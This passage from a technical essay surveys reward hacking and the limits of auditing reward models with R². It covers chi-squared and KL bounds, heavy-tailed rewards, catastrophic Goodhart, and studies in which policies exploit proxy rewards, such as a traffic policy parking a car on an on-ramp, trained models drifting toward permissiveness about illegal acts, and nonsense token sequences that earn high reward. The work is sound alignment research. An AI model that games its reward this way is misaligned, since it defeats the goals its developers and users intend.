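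Under joint normality, the average residual rises linearly with the reward, so responses 1σ above the mean reward have an average residual of 0.1σ, and those 3σ above it have an average of 0.3σ. The general limit doesn't assume this linear relationship, so it allows the residual to be negligible for most responses and very large for those with the highest rewards. Least-squares fitting ensures that the residual is uncorrelated with the explained reward, but not that the two are independent, so large residuals can still be concentrated among the responses with the highest rewards.

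Suppose the named objectives put half the responses 0.95σ above the mean and half 0.95σ below it. One response in a hundred in each half also gets a 3.2σ bonus for something outside those objectives. R² is then 0.9. Every response with the bonus outranks every response without it, so best-of-100 returns a response with the bonus whenever the sample includes one, which happens 63% of the time. Selection therefore raises the average residual by 2.0σ, which is close to the general limit of 2.2σ and eight times the rise in the jointly normal case.

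If the residuals are normal, even without joint normality, the limit is much lower (0.79σ instead of 2.22σ at n = 100), because the selected response's residual cannot exceed the largest of n normal draws. Much of what an auditor would like to conclude therefore depends on how common extreme residuals are, which R² does not measure.

Evidence on real reward models is mixed. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell. If the smaller models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, the score would have kept rising, so they conclude that the errors have some other distribution or that a different failure is involved.

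Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report a more favourable result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain in the large model's score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts for choosing among independent normal draws. However, they fitted only the peak of each curve, so the result doesn't describe what happens under stronger optimisation. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). An auditor who knows only the residual's variance should therefore quote the general limit.

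### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

The same inequality underlies the theory of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The theory starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks their real goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic where an on-ramp joins a highway. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, high average speed goes with short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy learned to park a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flowed quickly while the cars behind the parked one waited indefinitely.

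Their definitions use a reference policy, such as normal human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A correlated proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour the reference policy never shows.

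Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy in mean true reward and mean proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The theorem states that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

for every policy that never does anything the reference policy would never do. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the standardised proxy minus ρ times the standardised true reward, a difference whose variance is 1 − ρ². In multi-step tasks, χ² compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. For a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, it reduces to the divergence between responses defined above.

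With a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.66 for best-of-16, but no gain for best-of-100. With a correlation of 0.4, it guarantees no gain even for best-of-4. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet the theorem's lower bound is not above zero for any policy. The theorem can therefore certify some improvements, but a failure to certify one does not imply that hacking has occurred.

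It also suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this method in five environments. In the language-model test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward came from one with 8 billion. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best version and strength of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

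| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Best χ² penalty | Best KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.81 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 7.07 |

Each proxy was positively correlated with the true reward at the start, but every policy trained without a penalty ended up well below its reference policy. With a suitable penalty, every policy improved on its reference, though the language model improved only slightly. A separate LLM judge preferred the χ²-trained model's answers to the reference policy's in a median of 52.8% of comparisons, with all five runs between 52% and 54%. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one run fell to 12%.

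These results depend on choosing the right penalty strength. With a χ² penalty about a third as strong, the language model's true reward dropped to 14.05, below the reference policy's. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer does not have in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that the method's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the theorem does not apply. The original method estimates $w$ with a second network, and training that network for longer reduced the problem.

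### From the reward to the goal

The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* concerns the correlation between a proxy and the true goal. It also applies to an audit if the explained reward takes the place of the true goal and the actual reward takes the place of the proxy. The correlation between these two rewards equals the square root of R² when the auditor fits by least squares. The theorem then guarantees that optimising the actual reward also raises the explained reward, provided optimisation is light enough.

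Liu and colleagues prove a tighter version, which subtracts the square of the proxy's gain from χ². In audit terms, if the reward gains $g$ standard deviations in total, then

$$\text{gain in explained reward}\;\ge\;\sigma\left(R^2g-\sqrt{R^2(1-R^2)(\chi^2-g^2)}\right)$$

For a normally distributed reward and an R² of 0.9, the named objectives must supply at least 76% of the gain from best-of-4, 55% from best-of-16 and 12% from best-of-100. These minimums are the strongest argument for a high R². An auditor who has measured R² properly can guarantee that light selection works mostly through the named objectives, even if the unexplained part is as unfavourable as possible. The guarantee ends at around n = 140, where the explained reward could fall while the actual reward rises.

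The theorem's conclusion about the true goal does not carry over, because the audit never measures the goal. Connecting the reward to the goal requires another correlation. Let $a$ be the correlation between the reward and the explained reward, and $b$ the correlation between the explained reward and the goal, both on the reference policy's responses. Then

$$\text{correlation of reward with goal}\;\ge\;ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

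With an R² of 0.9, $a$ is 0.95. If $b$ is 0.9, the correlation between the reward and the goal is at least 0.72. If $b$ is 0.5, the minimum is 0.20, and if $b$ is below about 0.32, the correlation may be zero or negative. Even a correlation of 0.72 guarantees little under optimisation. If the reward is normally distributed, the guaranteed gain in the goal is 0.33 standard deviations at n = 4, and no gain is guaranteed at n = 16.

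Laidlaw and colleagues give one way to establish that a learned reward correlates with the true reward. They prove that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if the learned reward's mean squared error against the true reward is at most ε times the true reward's variance. Using this result requires measurements of the true reward, such as careful human ratings of responses from the reference policy. A regression of the learned reward on an LLM judge's scores cannot replace these measurements.

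### The premises of a safety argument

Before concluding from a high R² that training on a reward is safe, a developer also has to establish that the named objectives and the trade-offs between them are acceptable. The higher the R², the more surely training will promote those objectives, including any that the developer would reject, such as the permissiveness about illegal acts that Chen and colleagues found in a helpfulness reward. The guarantee also covers only the weighted sum of the objectives, so training may lower one, such as accuracy, if it raises another by enough to compensate.

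Optimisation must also be limited, as measured by χ² or something equally strict. To keep the residual's contribution below half a standard deviation, best-of-4 needs an R² of 0.81, best-of-16 needs 0.97 and best-of-100 needs 0.995. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further. Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, and χ² is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$. At a KL divergence of 5, an R² of 0.9 therefore allows the average residual to move by 3.8σ or more. The usual KL penalty does not cap χ², and Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. They propose a training method that also penalises χ². *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes an inference-time version, which accepts or rejects sampled responses to keep the result close to the reference policy as measured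 by χ².

Checking that χ² is small is difficult because a few responses with very large ratios can account for most of it. In their multi-step experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end to keep their estimate stable, which tends to hide the ratios that matter most. Small changes can also add up when a policy acts over many steps, as in the insulin simulation, where small changes to individual doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in individual choices cannot in general prevent reward hacking, so the developer of an agent that acts over many steps has to limit changes in the situations the agent reaches.

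The remaining premise is that the audit samples come from the reference policy. If the auditor used a public dataset or another model's answers, the relevant χ² is between the trained policy and that sample, and it can be very large even when training changes little. The same applies to prompts. If an audit contains no medical questions, its R² does not limit the residual in answers to medical questions, however lightly the developer optimises. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as worsening when a policy drifts from the reward model's training data.

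Pooling responses from several checkpoints, as Obj-Disco does, can limit χ². If the pool draws equally on T checkpoints and the final policy is one of them, no response can be more than T times as common under the final policy as in the pool, so χ² is at most T − 1. With five checkpoints and a pooled R² of 0.9, the final policy's average residual is within 0.63σ of the pool's average, however far training has moved the policy. If the developer trains the policy further, this limit no longer applies and the auditor has to sample its responses again.

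## Rare extreme rewards and what optimisation does with them

R² averages squared errors over all the audited responses, so a kind of response that turns up once in 10,000 hardly affects it. Optimisation gives high-scoring responses far more weight than R² does. In best-of-64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for two reward models whose responses are equally good, on average, at every score rank except in the top fraction δ. The average quality of the best-of-n response can differ between the two models by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of possible quality. For δ = 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.16% at n = 16 but 63% at n = 10,000, so a fault that barely affects tests at small n can have a large effect at large n.

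### A rare response and an R² of 99.75%

In an invented example, one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is of a rare kind, and the rest are ordinary. The ordinary responses' rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the named objectives predict them exactly. The rare responses always score 5, for a reason not included in the explanation. They are average on the named objectives, so their explained reward is 0 and their residual is 5.

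The mean squared residual is 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025, and the variance of the reward is about 1.0024, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.0025}{1.0024}=0.9975$$

An audit of 5,000 responses has a 61% chance of containing no rare ones, in which case R² is 100%. But among responses that score 5 or more, rare ones outnumber ordinary ones by about 350 to 1. Like Chicago's 1995 heat wave, the rare responses barely affect R².

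### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the probability ratio between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. It is an average over the new policy's outputs, so making a rare response much more common adds little to the divergence as long as the response stays rare. Raising the rare kind from 0.01% to 1% of outputs makes it 100 times as common but adds only 0.036 nats. It also adds 0.05 to the mean reward, which exceeds the penalty when the penalty strength β is 1.

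The policy that maximises the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence has a closed form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

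Each response's old probability is thus multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. The rare kind gets a total weight of $0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}$. For a normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$, which gives the ordinary kind a total weight of $0.9999\,e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. Therefore

$$\text{share of the rare kind}=\frac{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}}{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}+0.9999\,e^{1/(2\beta^2)}}$$

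| β | Weight, ordinary kind | Weight, rare kind | Share of the rare kind | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward | Mean explained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.015 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 2.20 | 23% | 3.1 | 2.69 | 1.54 |
| 0.4 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 54% | 5.7 | 3.85 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 259 | 1,731 | 87% | 8.3 | 4.78 | 0.43 |

As β falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the mean reward rises by two points while the mean explained reward drops by more than one point. This is consistent with the chi-squared bound. At β = 0.4, the average residual rises by 2.7 points, and the bound is 2.8.

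The rare kind's share peaks at 96% when β is 0.2. At smaller β, ordinary responses with scores well above 5 become more common, and by β = 0.1 the rare kind's share has fallen back to 1 in 10,000. But the mean reward is then 10, which the reference policy would reach about once in 10²³ responses. Rewards may not follow the normal curve that far out, so the recovery at very small β gives no reassurance in practice.

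### Light and heavy tails

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the share of responses with a reward above t. The reward has a heavy tail if this share falls more slowly than every exponential curve as t grows, which means that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,\bar F(t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0$$

Otherwise the tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal and Student's t-distributions have heavy ones. A value ten standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 10²³ draws from a normal distribution, once in 60,000 from an exponential one, and once in 4,800 from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

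If the reward has a heavy tail, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β. Z is then infinite too, and no policy is optimal, because for any policy there is another that scores better.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by writing the reward as utility, which is what the developer wants, plus an error. An auditor can treat the explained reward as the utility and the residual as the error.

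Their main theorem assumes that the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy. Under these assumptions, however high the target mean reward and however small the KL budget, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the budget.

To prove it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of the responses that score above t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. These responses score more than t, so they contribute at least c to the mean. For large t the KL divergence is at most about

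$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases, while the contribution to the mean stays at c or more. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty does not shrink to zero. With a normal tail, it grows in proportion to t², so the penalty rises.

The table shows this construction with c = 10 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Values of this distribution above a high threshold t average 1.5t.

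| Threshold t | Share above t in the reference policy | Share above t in the new policy | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 900 billion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 900 trillion | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

If the reward were normal with the same standard deviation, a mean of 15 would require at least 37.5 nats. The policy in the last row is hard to distinguish from the reference policy by reading its outputs, because 9,999 in 10,000 of them come from the reference policy's distribution.

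Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which write one token at a time, provided the reward depends only on the finished text. If utility has a light tail, a small KL divergence from the reference policy also implies a small change in average utility, so some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while providing no more utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it can happen even when the error is not independent of utility.

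The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A policy can learn only from responses it generates, and a run of a billion responses would almost certainly include none of the 1-in-900-trillion responses. Reinforcement learning would have to reach them through less extreme responses that are also rewarded.

The results for light tails are more encouraging. Limiting the KL divergence then limits the mean reward, and the gain in reward goes to zero as the divergence does. If error and utility are also independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

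The assumption that errors are independent of quality may not hold, because real errors are probably related to quality. In one of the paper's counterexamples, utility is normally distributed. The error is also normal when utility is within one standard deviation of its mean, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from responses with large errors, so selecting for reward never raises average utility by more than one standard deviation. Gui and colleagues find worse outcomes when errors are normal but larger for bad responses. In their simulations, selecting from more candidates eventually gave responses worse than a random choice, even in cases where the reward could rank pairs with up to 83% accuracy.

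The guarantee also applies only in the limit as β approaches zero. The reward in the 1-in-10,000 example has a light tail because it follows a normal curve above 5. The explained reward eventually rises without limit, but before that, most outputs are of the rare kind over a wide range of β.

### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a real policy's output.

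They also ran an automatic search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only a few points, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of outputs would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against the extreme rewards that the heavy-tail theorem requires, at least among sequences the search could reach. It is weaker evidence against moderately high rewards for moderately rare responses. A sample of 16,000 responses would contain at most one or two of the rare kind from the worked example, and the plots would look normal either way.

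Later evidence supports the same conclusion for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study their effects. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, and trained a small model on the result. Under a KL penalty, the model's score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed.

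This transformation preserves the order of the responses. Best-of-n depends only on which responses rank highest, so it would return the same responses before and after. Heavy tails in the reward itself are therefore a problem for methods that use the size of the reward, such as KL-penalised training.

Heavy tails can also appear during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model from the Skywork family by passing token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt. The policy found nonsensical sequences with abnormally high rewards, and the upper tail of the reward distribution became heavier under a KL penalty. Developers do not normally give a reward model input in this form, but the result is a reason to measure tails again after training, because the reference policy's responses may not contain the sequences that cause them.

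### Correlation and joint extremes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how well a measure tracks a goal among the options that score highest on the measure. In their model the measure is the goal plus an independent discrepancy. They get different answers for different tails:

- If the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, the correlation among the top options fades, but extremely slowly.
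- If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy exponential, the correlation falls to zero. Further selection is useless but harmless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.
- If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, the correlation turns negative. Further selection then lowers the goal, eventually to the level of no selection at all, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

For power-law discrepancies, they suggest as a rule of thumb that, with an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. In an audit, R² takes the place of ρ². An R² of 90% would then permit selecting the top third, and 99.75% the top 5%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require an R² of 99.99%, which is a correlation of 0.99995. The permitted amount of optimisation depends on the tail at least as much as on R². With normal errors, an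 R² of 90% keeps the reward informative down to roughly the top 1%, and an R² of 99.75% keeps it informative far beyond any selection a developer could carry out.

They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how easily its users become hooked. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the users' real satisfaction. The setting that scored best on the measure produced a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting produced 56,539.

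Risk managers in finance met the same problem when they used correlations to judge whether two investments would crash together. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace several common fallacies to the assumption that all risks behave like normal and other elliptical distributions, for which correlation is a natural measure. A separate quantity, the tail-dependence coefficient, describes how often two variables are extreme together. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) survey ways to estimate it in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*. For the upper tail, it is the limit, as q approaches 1, of

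$$P\left(Y \text{ is above its } q\text{-quantile}\;\middle|\;X \text{ is above its } q\text{-quantile}\right)$$

Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to an R² of 90%, have a tail dependence coefficient of 0. If they instead follow a joint t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the coefficient is 0.76.

In the 1-in-10,000 example, the reward and the explained reward have a correlation of 0.999. But the top 1 in 10,000 responses by reward are almost all of the rare kind, whose explained reward is average. Only about 0.3% of these top responses are also in the top 1 in 10,000 by explained reward. The tail-dependence coefficient would not reveal this either. It describes the limit of increasing rarity, where the two rewards agree perfectly because the explanation is exact for every response that scores above 5. The overlap therefore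 has to be measured at the level of rarity that optimisation will reach.

### Over-optimisation curves

In the worked example, explained reward falls in the pattern that researchers call over-optimisation. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the rise and fall of their large reward model's score with the curve $d(a-bd)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes similar declines in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

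Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suggest that these declines occur because the errors depend on utility, since responses with large errors may have features that are bad in themselves.

Newer experiments can use checkable answers in place of a second reward model. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) generated up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions with several small policies, then selected among them with four reward models. Accuracy typically rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They also estimated the shape of the upper end of the reward distribution for each of 500 prompts. The shape varied widely, so a check that pools all prompts can miss the dangerous ones.

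Gui and colleagues found failures to be less common. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as responses overall. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. On that task, picking the program that Nemotron-340B, a very large reward model, scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 7.6 percentage points less often than picking one at random. For a seven-billion-parameter Starling model, probably the same one that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed, the drop was 16.5 points.

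In these cases, each reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses, a simple average, was almost as good a predictor of where a limit on n would help as a statistic computed from the top scores alone (an AUC of 0.97 against 0.98). But each prompt had just 32 responses, so the experiment could only reveal faults that affect a sizeable part of the top few per cent.

Reinforcement learning can do damage faster. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to answer legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right before training to wrong after it, and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that is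 an average per token, as is common in training software, the divergence over a whole answer is hundreds of times larger.

### What the remedies require

Early stopping works if something other than the reward shows when to stop, but KL divergence alone is a poor guide. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a training method that encourages varied output instead of penalising distance from the reference policy. At similar KL divergences, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had not collapsed, while one with 2.8 billion was severely over-optimised.

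In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct signal. They train a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, then look for responses whose internal representations are outliers relative to those of responses from before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward were consistently outliers, so developers can stop training when the share of outliers rises. The method works only if harmful responses are outliers in that particular reward model, and the team relied on GPT-4 to identify which responses exploited the reward.

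Stopping optimisation when the mean explained reward peaks may still be unsafe. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the peak is at a β of about 0.53, where the policy would produce the rare kind of output 17% of the time. Stopping at the peak is safe only if the rare kind is no worse than a low-quality answer.

Capping the reward works if the cap is well below the rewards that cause trouble. A cap of 5 would not affect the rare kind. With a cap of 3, its share at β = 0.4 drops from 54% to 1%, and never exceeds 7% however small β becomes, because many ordinary responses also reach the cap. But the policy then has no incentive to improve on a response that scores 3. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping has worked for Atari games, but that an agent trading shares with a clipped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Capping therefore works only if differences beyond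 the cap also don't matter.

A limit on probability ratios directly caps how common a rare kind of response can become. If no response may become more than 100 times as common as under the reference policy, a kind that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 attempts can't exceed 1% of outputs, whatever its reward. The developer needs to know that the reference policy produces the harmful kind that rarely, and that 1% is tolerable, which it would not be for help with a serious crime. The same cap applies to a correct solution that the reference policy finds equally rarely.

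Rényi divergences offer a softer version, penalising large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward even for many heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments with artificially heavy tails, the judge's score levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. The order-2 optimum multiplies each probability by a factor that grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the reward above some threshold. In the worked example, this slows the growth of the rare kind but doesn't stop it. When the mean reward reaches 4.0, the rare kind makes up 34% of outputs under the order-2 penalty and 60% under the KL penalty. Hsu and colleagues found that, in practice, a selection rule based on χ² avoided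 the decline but stopped improving early.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons requires enough data of the right kind. In a model with independent normal rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once data is the limiting factor, each additional nat of useful KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

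The comparisons must also include the rare responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Ten thousand comparisons between responses from the reference policy would contain about two of them, too few to correct their score reliably. If the responses come from the policy optimised at β = 0.4, more than half are of the rare kind, and the error is easy to correct if the people comparing them recognise it. If those people prefer the rare responses for the same reason that the reward model scores them highly, the new comparisons will reinforce the error.

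## Where a dangerous incentive can sit

A harmful incentive can leave R² almost unchanged even if it affects more than one response in 10,000. The variance a behaviour contributes depends on how often it occurs and how many points it earns, not on how harmful it is. The incentive may be on the auditor's list with a small weight, be missing from the list, or add to the weight of an objective that sounds harmless.

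### Frequency, squared size and harm

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of $c$ points for a behaviour, a share $p$ of the responses show it, and it occurs independently of everything else that affects the score. The bonus then contributes

$$c^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

to the variance of the reward. Take a reward with a standard deviation of 1. A half-point bonus for bullet points, which half the responses use, accounts for 6.25% of the variance. The same half-point bonus for instructions on breaking into a house, which one response in 200 contains, accounts for 0.12%. The first share is 50 times the second. Yet when a user asks how to break into a house, the second bonus pushes the policy just as hard as the first.

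Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asks how much of the variance in the result of a single at bat in major league baseball comes from differences in players' skill. The share is far smaller than people expect. Suppose, in round figures, that the average player gets a hit 27% of the time and that players' true averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Skill then contributes a variance of 0.025², or about 0.0006, to a total variance of 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, so it explains about 0.3% of the variance in the outcome.

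Over a season of 500 turns at bat, most of the luck averages out, and the same differences in skill account for about 61% of the variance in players' season averages. Abelson calls the percentage of variance a misleading index of influence, and the warning also holds for training. An optimiser applies the same small preference to many thousands of responses, so the noise around any one of them matters little.

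In the Physicians' Health Study, a well-known example from medicine, American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo. By the preliminary report in 1988, 189 of the 11,034 doctors on the placebo had had a heart attack, compared with 104 of the 11,037 on aspirin. Aspirin had cut the rate by 45%, but the correlation between treatment and outcome was only 0.034, so treatment accounted for about 0.1% of the variance. Few doctors in either group had a heart attack, and knowing which pill a doctor took hardly helps predict whether he had one.

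Squaring also distorts comparisons between effects. Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, gives the example of two variables that correlate with an outcome at 0.60 and 0.30. A one-standard-deviation change in the first predicts twice as large a change in the outcome as the same change in the second, but the first variable's share of the variance is four times as large (36% against 9%). He recommends comparing the square roots of the shares. The discrepancy grows as the effects become more unequal, so it is largest for the smallest objectives on an auditor's list.

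### A weight of 0.08

The safety case study in the Obj-Disco paper is the best evidence on small weights. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the HH-RLHF dialogues, then used GRPO to train it on a small helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2. The prompts came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, in which people often try to draw out harmful answers.

If the judge's scores on the three objectives from the representative run are equally spread and uncorrelated, each objective's share of the explained variance is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squares:

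| Objective | Weight | Squared weight | Share of explained variance | Weight relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, clear practical advice | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 61% | 100% |
| Length and verbosity | 0.27 | 0.0729 | 36% | 77% |
| Permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 3% | 23% |

If the auditor left permissiveness out of an explanation with an R² of 90%, the R² would only fall to 87%. By Del Giudice's measure, however, the push towards permissiveness is almost a quarter as strong as the push towards specific advice. The true shares of variance depend on how widely the scores spread. On prompts like these, the policy may well refuse some requests and grant others, which would raise permissiveness's share above 3%.

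The omission would not be visible in the share of the gain either. Raising all three scores from 0 to 1 would add 0.70 points to the reward, and permissiveness accounts for only 0.08 of those points. A policy trained only on the other two objectives could therefore achieve 89% of the largest possible gain without becoming any more permissive. Its Model-Fit would be even higher if the predicted reward is positive when all three scores are zero.

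Chen and colleagues repeated the search 34 times and compared it with several simpler methods. GPT-4.1-mini then read each objective and flagged those that were clearly misaligned.

| Method | How it finds objectives | Runs with a flagged objective |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | Proposes them from the prompts with the largest residuals | 20 of 34 (58.8%) |
| Fixed-15 | Selects from 15 objectives prepared in advance | 15 of 34 (44.1%) |
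| Obj-Disco with random sampling | Proposes them from prompts drawn at random | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| Fixed-3 | Selects from three objectives prepared in advance | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| Iter-Filter | Proposes many at once and discards those that fail the two checks | 7 of 34 (20.6%) |
| Limited-Zero-Shot | Asks for a complete list after showing three prompts | 2 of 34 (5.9%) |
| Zero-Shot | Asks for a complete list after showing 25 prompts | 0 of 34 |

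Obj-Disco did best, but its lead over Fixed-15 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Its lead over the other methods is clearer, especially over Zero-Shot. In the representative run, Zero-Shot attributed the same reward to factual accuracy and informative detail (0.59) and to coherence and relevance (0.16), a description developers would welcome.

### The runs that found nothing

Fourteen of Obj-Disco's 34 runs produced no flagged objective. Chen and colleagues read samples from the final policy and confirmed that the misaligned behaviours were there, so these runs were misses. One clean run is weak reassurance. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a reward contains an incentive for such behaviour, and the method never raises a false alarm, one clean run lowers that probability to 29%. Five clean runs would lower it to about 1%, but only if their misses are independent. Runs that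 use the same proposer, judge and prompts could all miss the same incentive.

The chance of finding any particular harm is lower than 58.8%, because the successful runs found different ones. The paper prints the objectives from four runs:

| Run | Objective that raises concern | Weight | Other objectives, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
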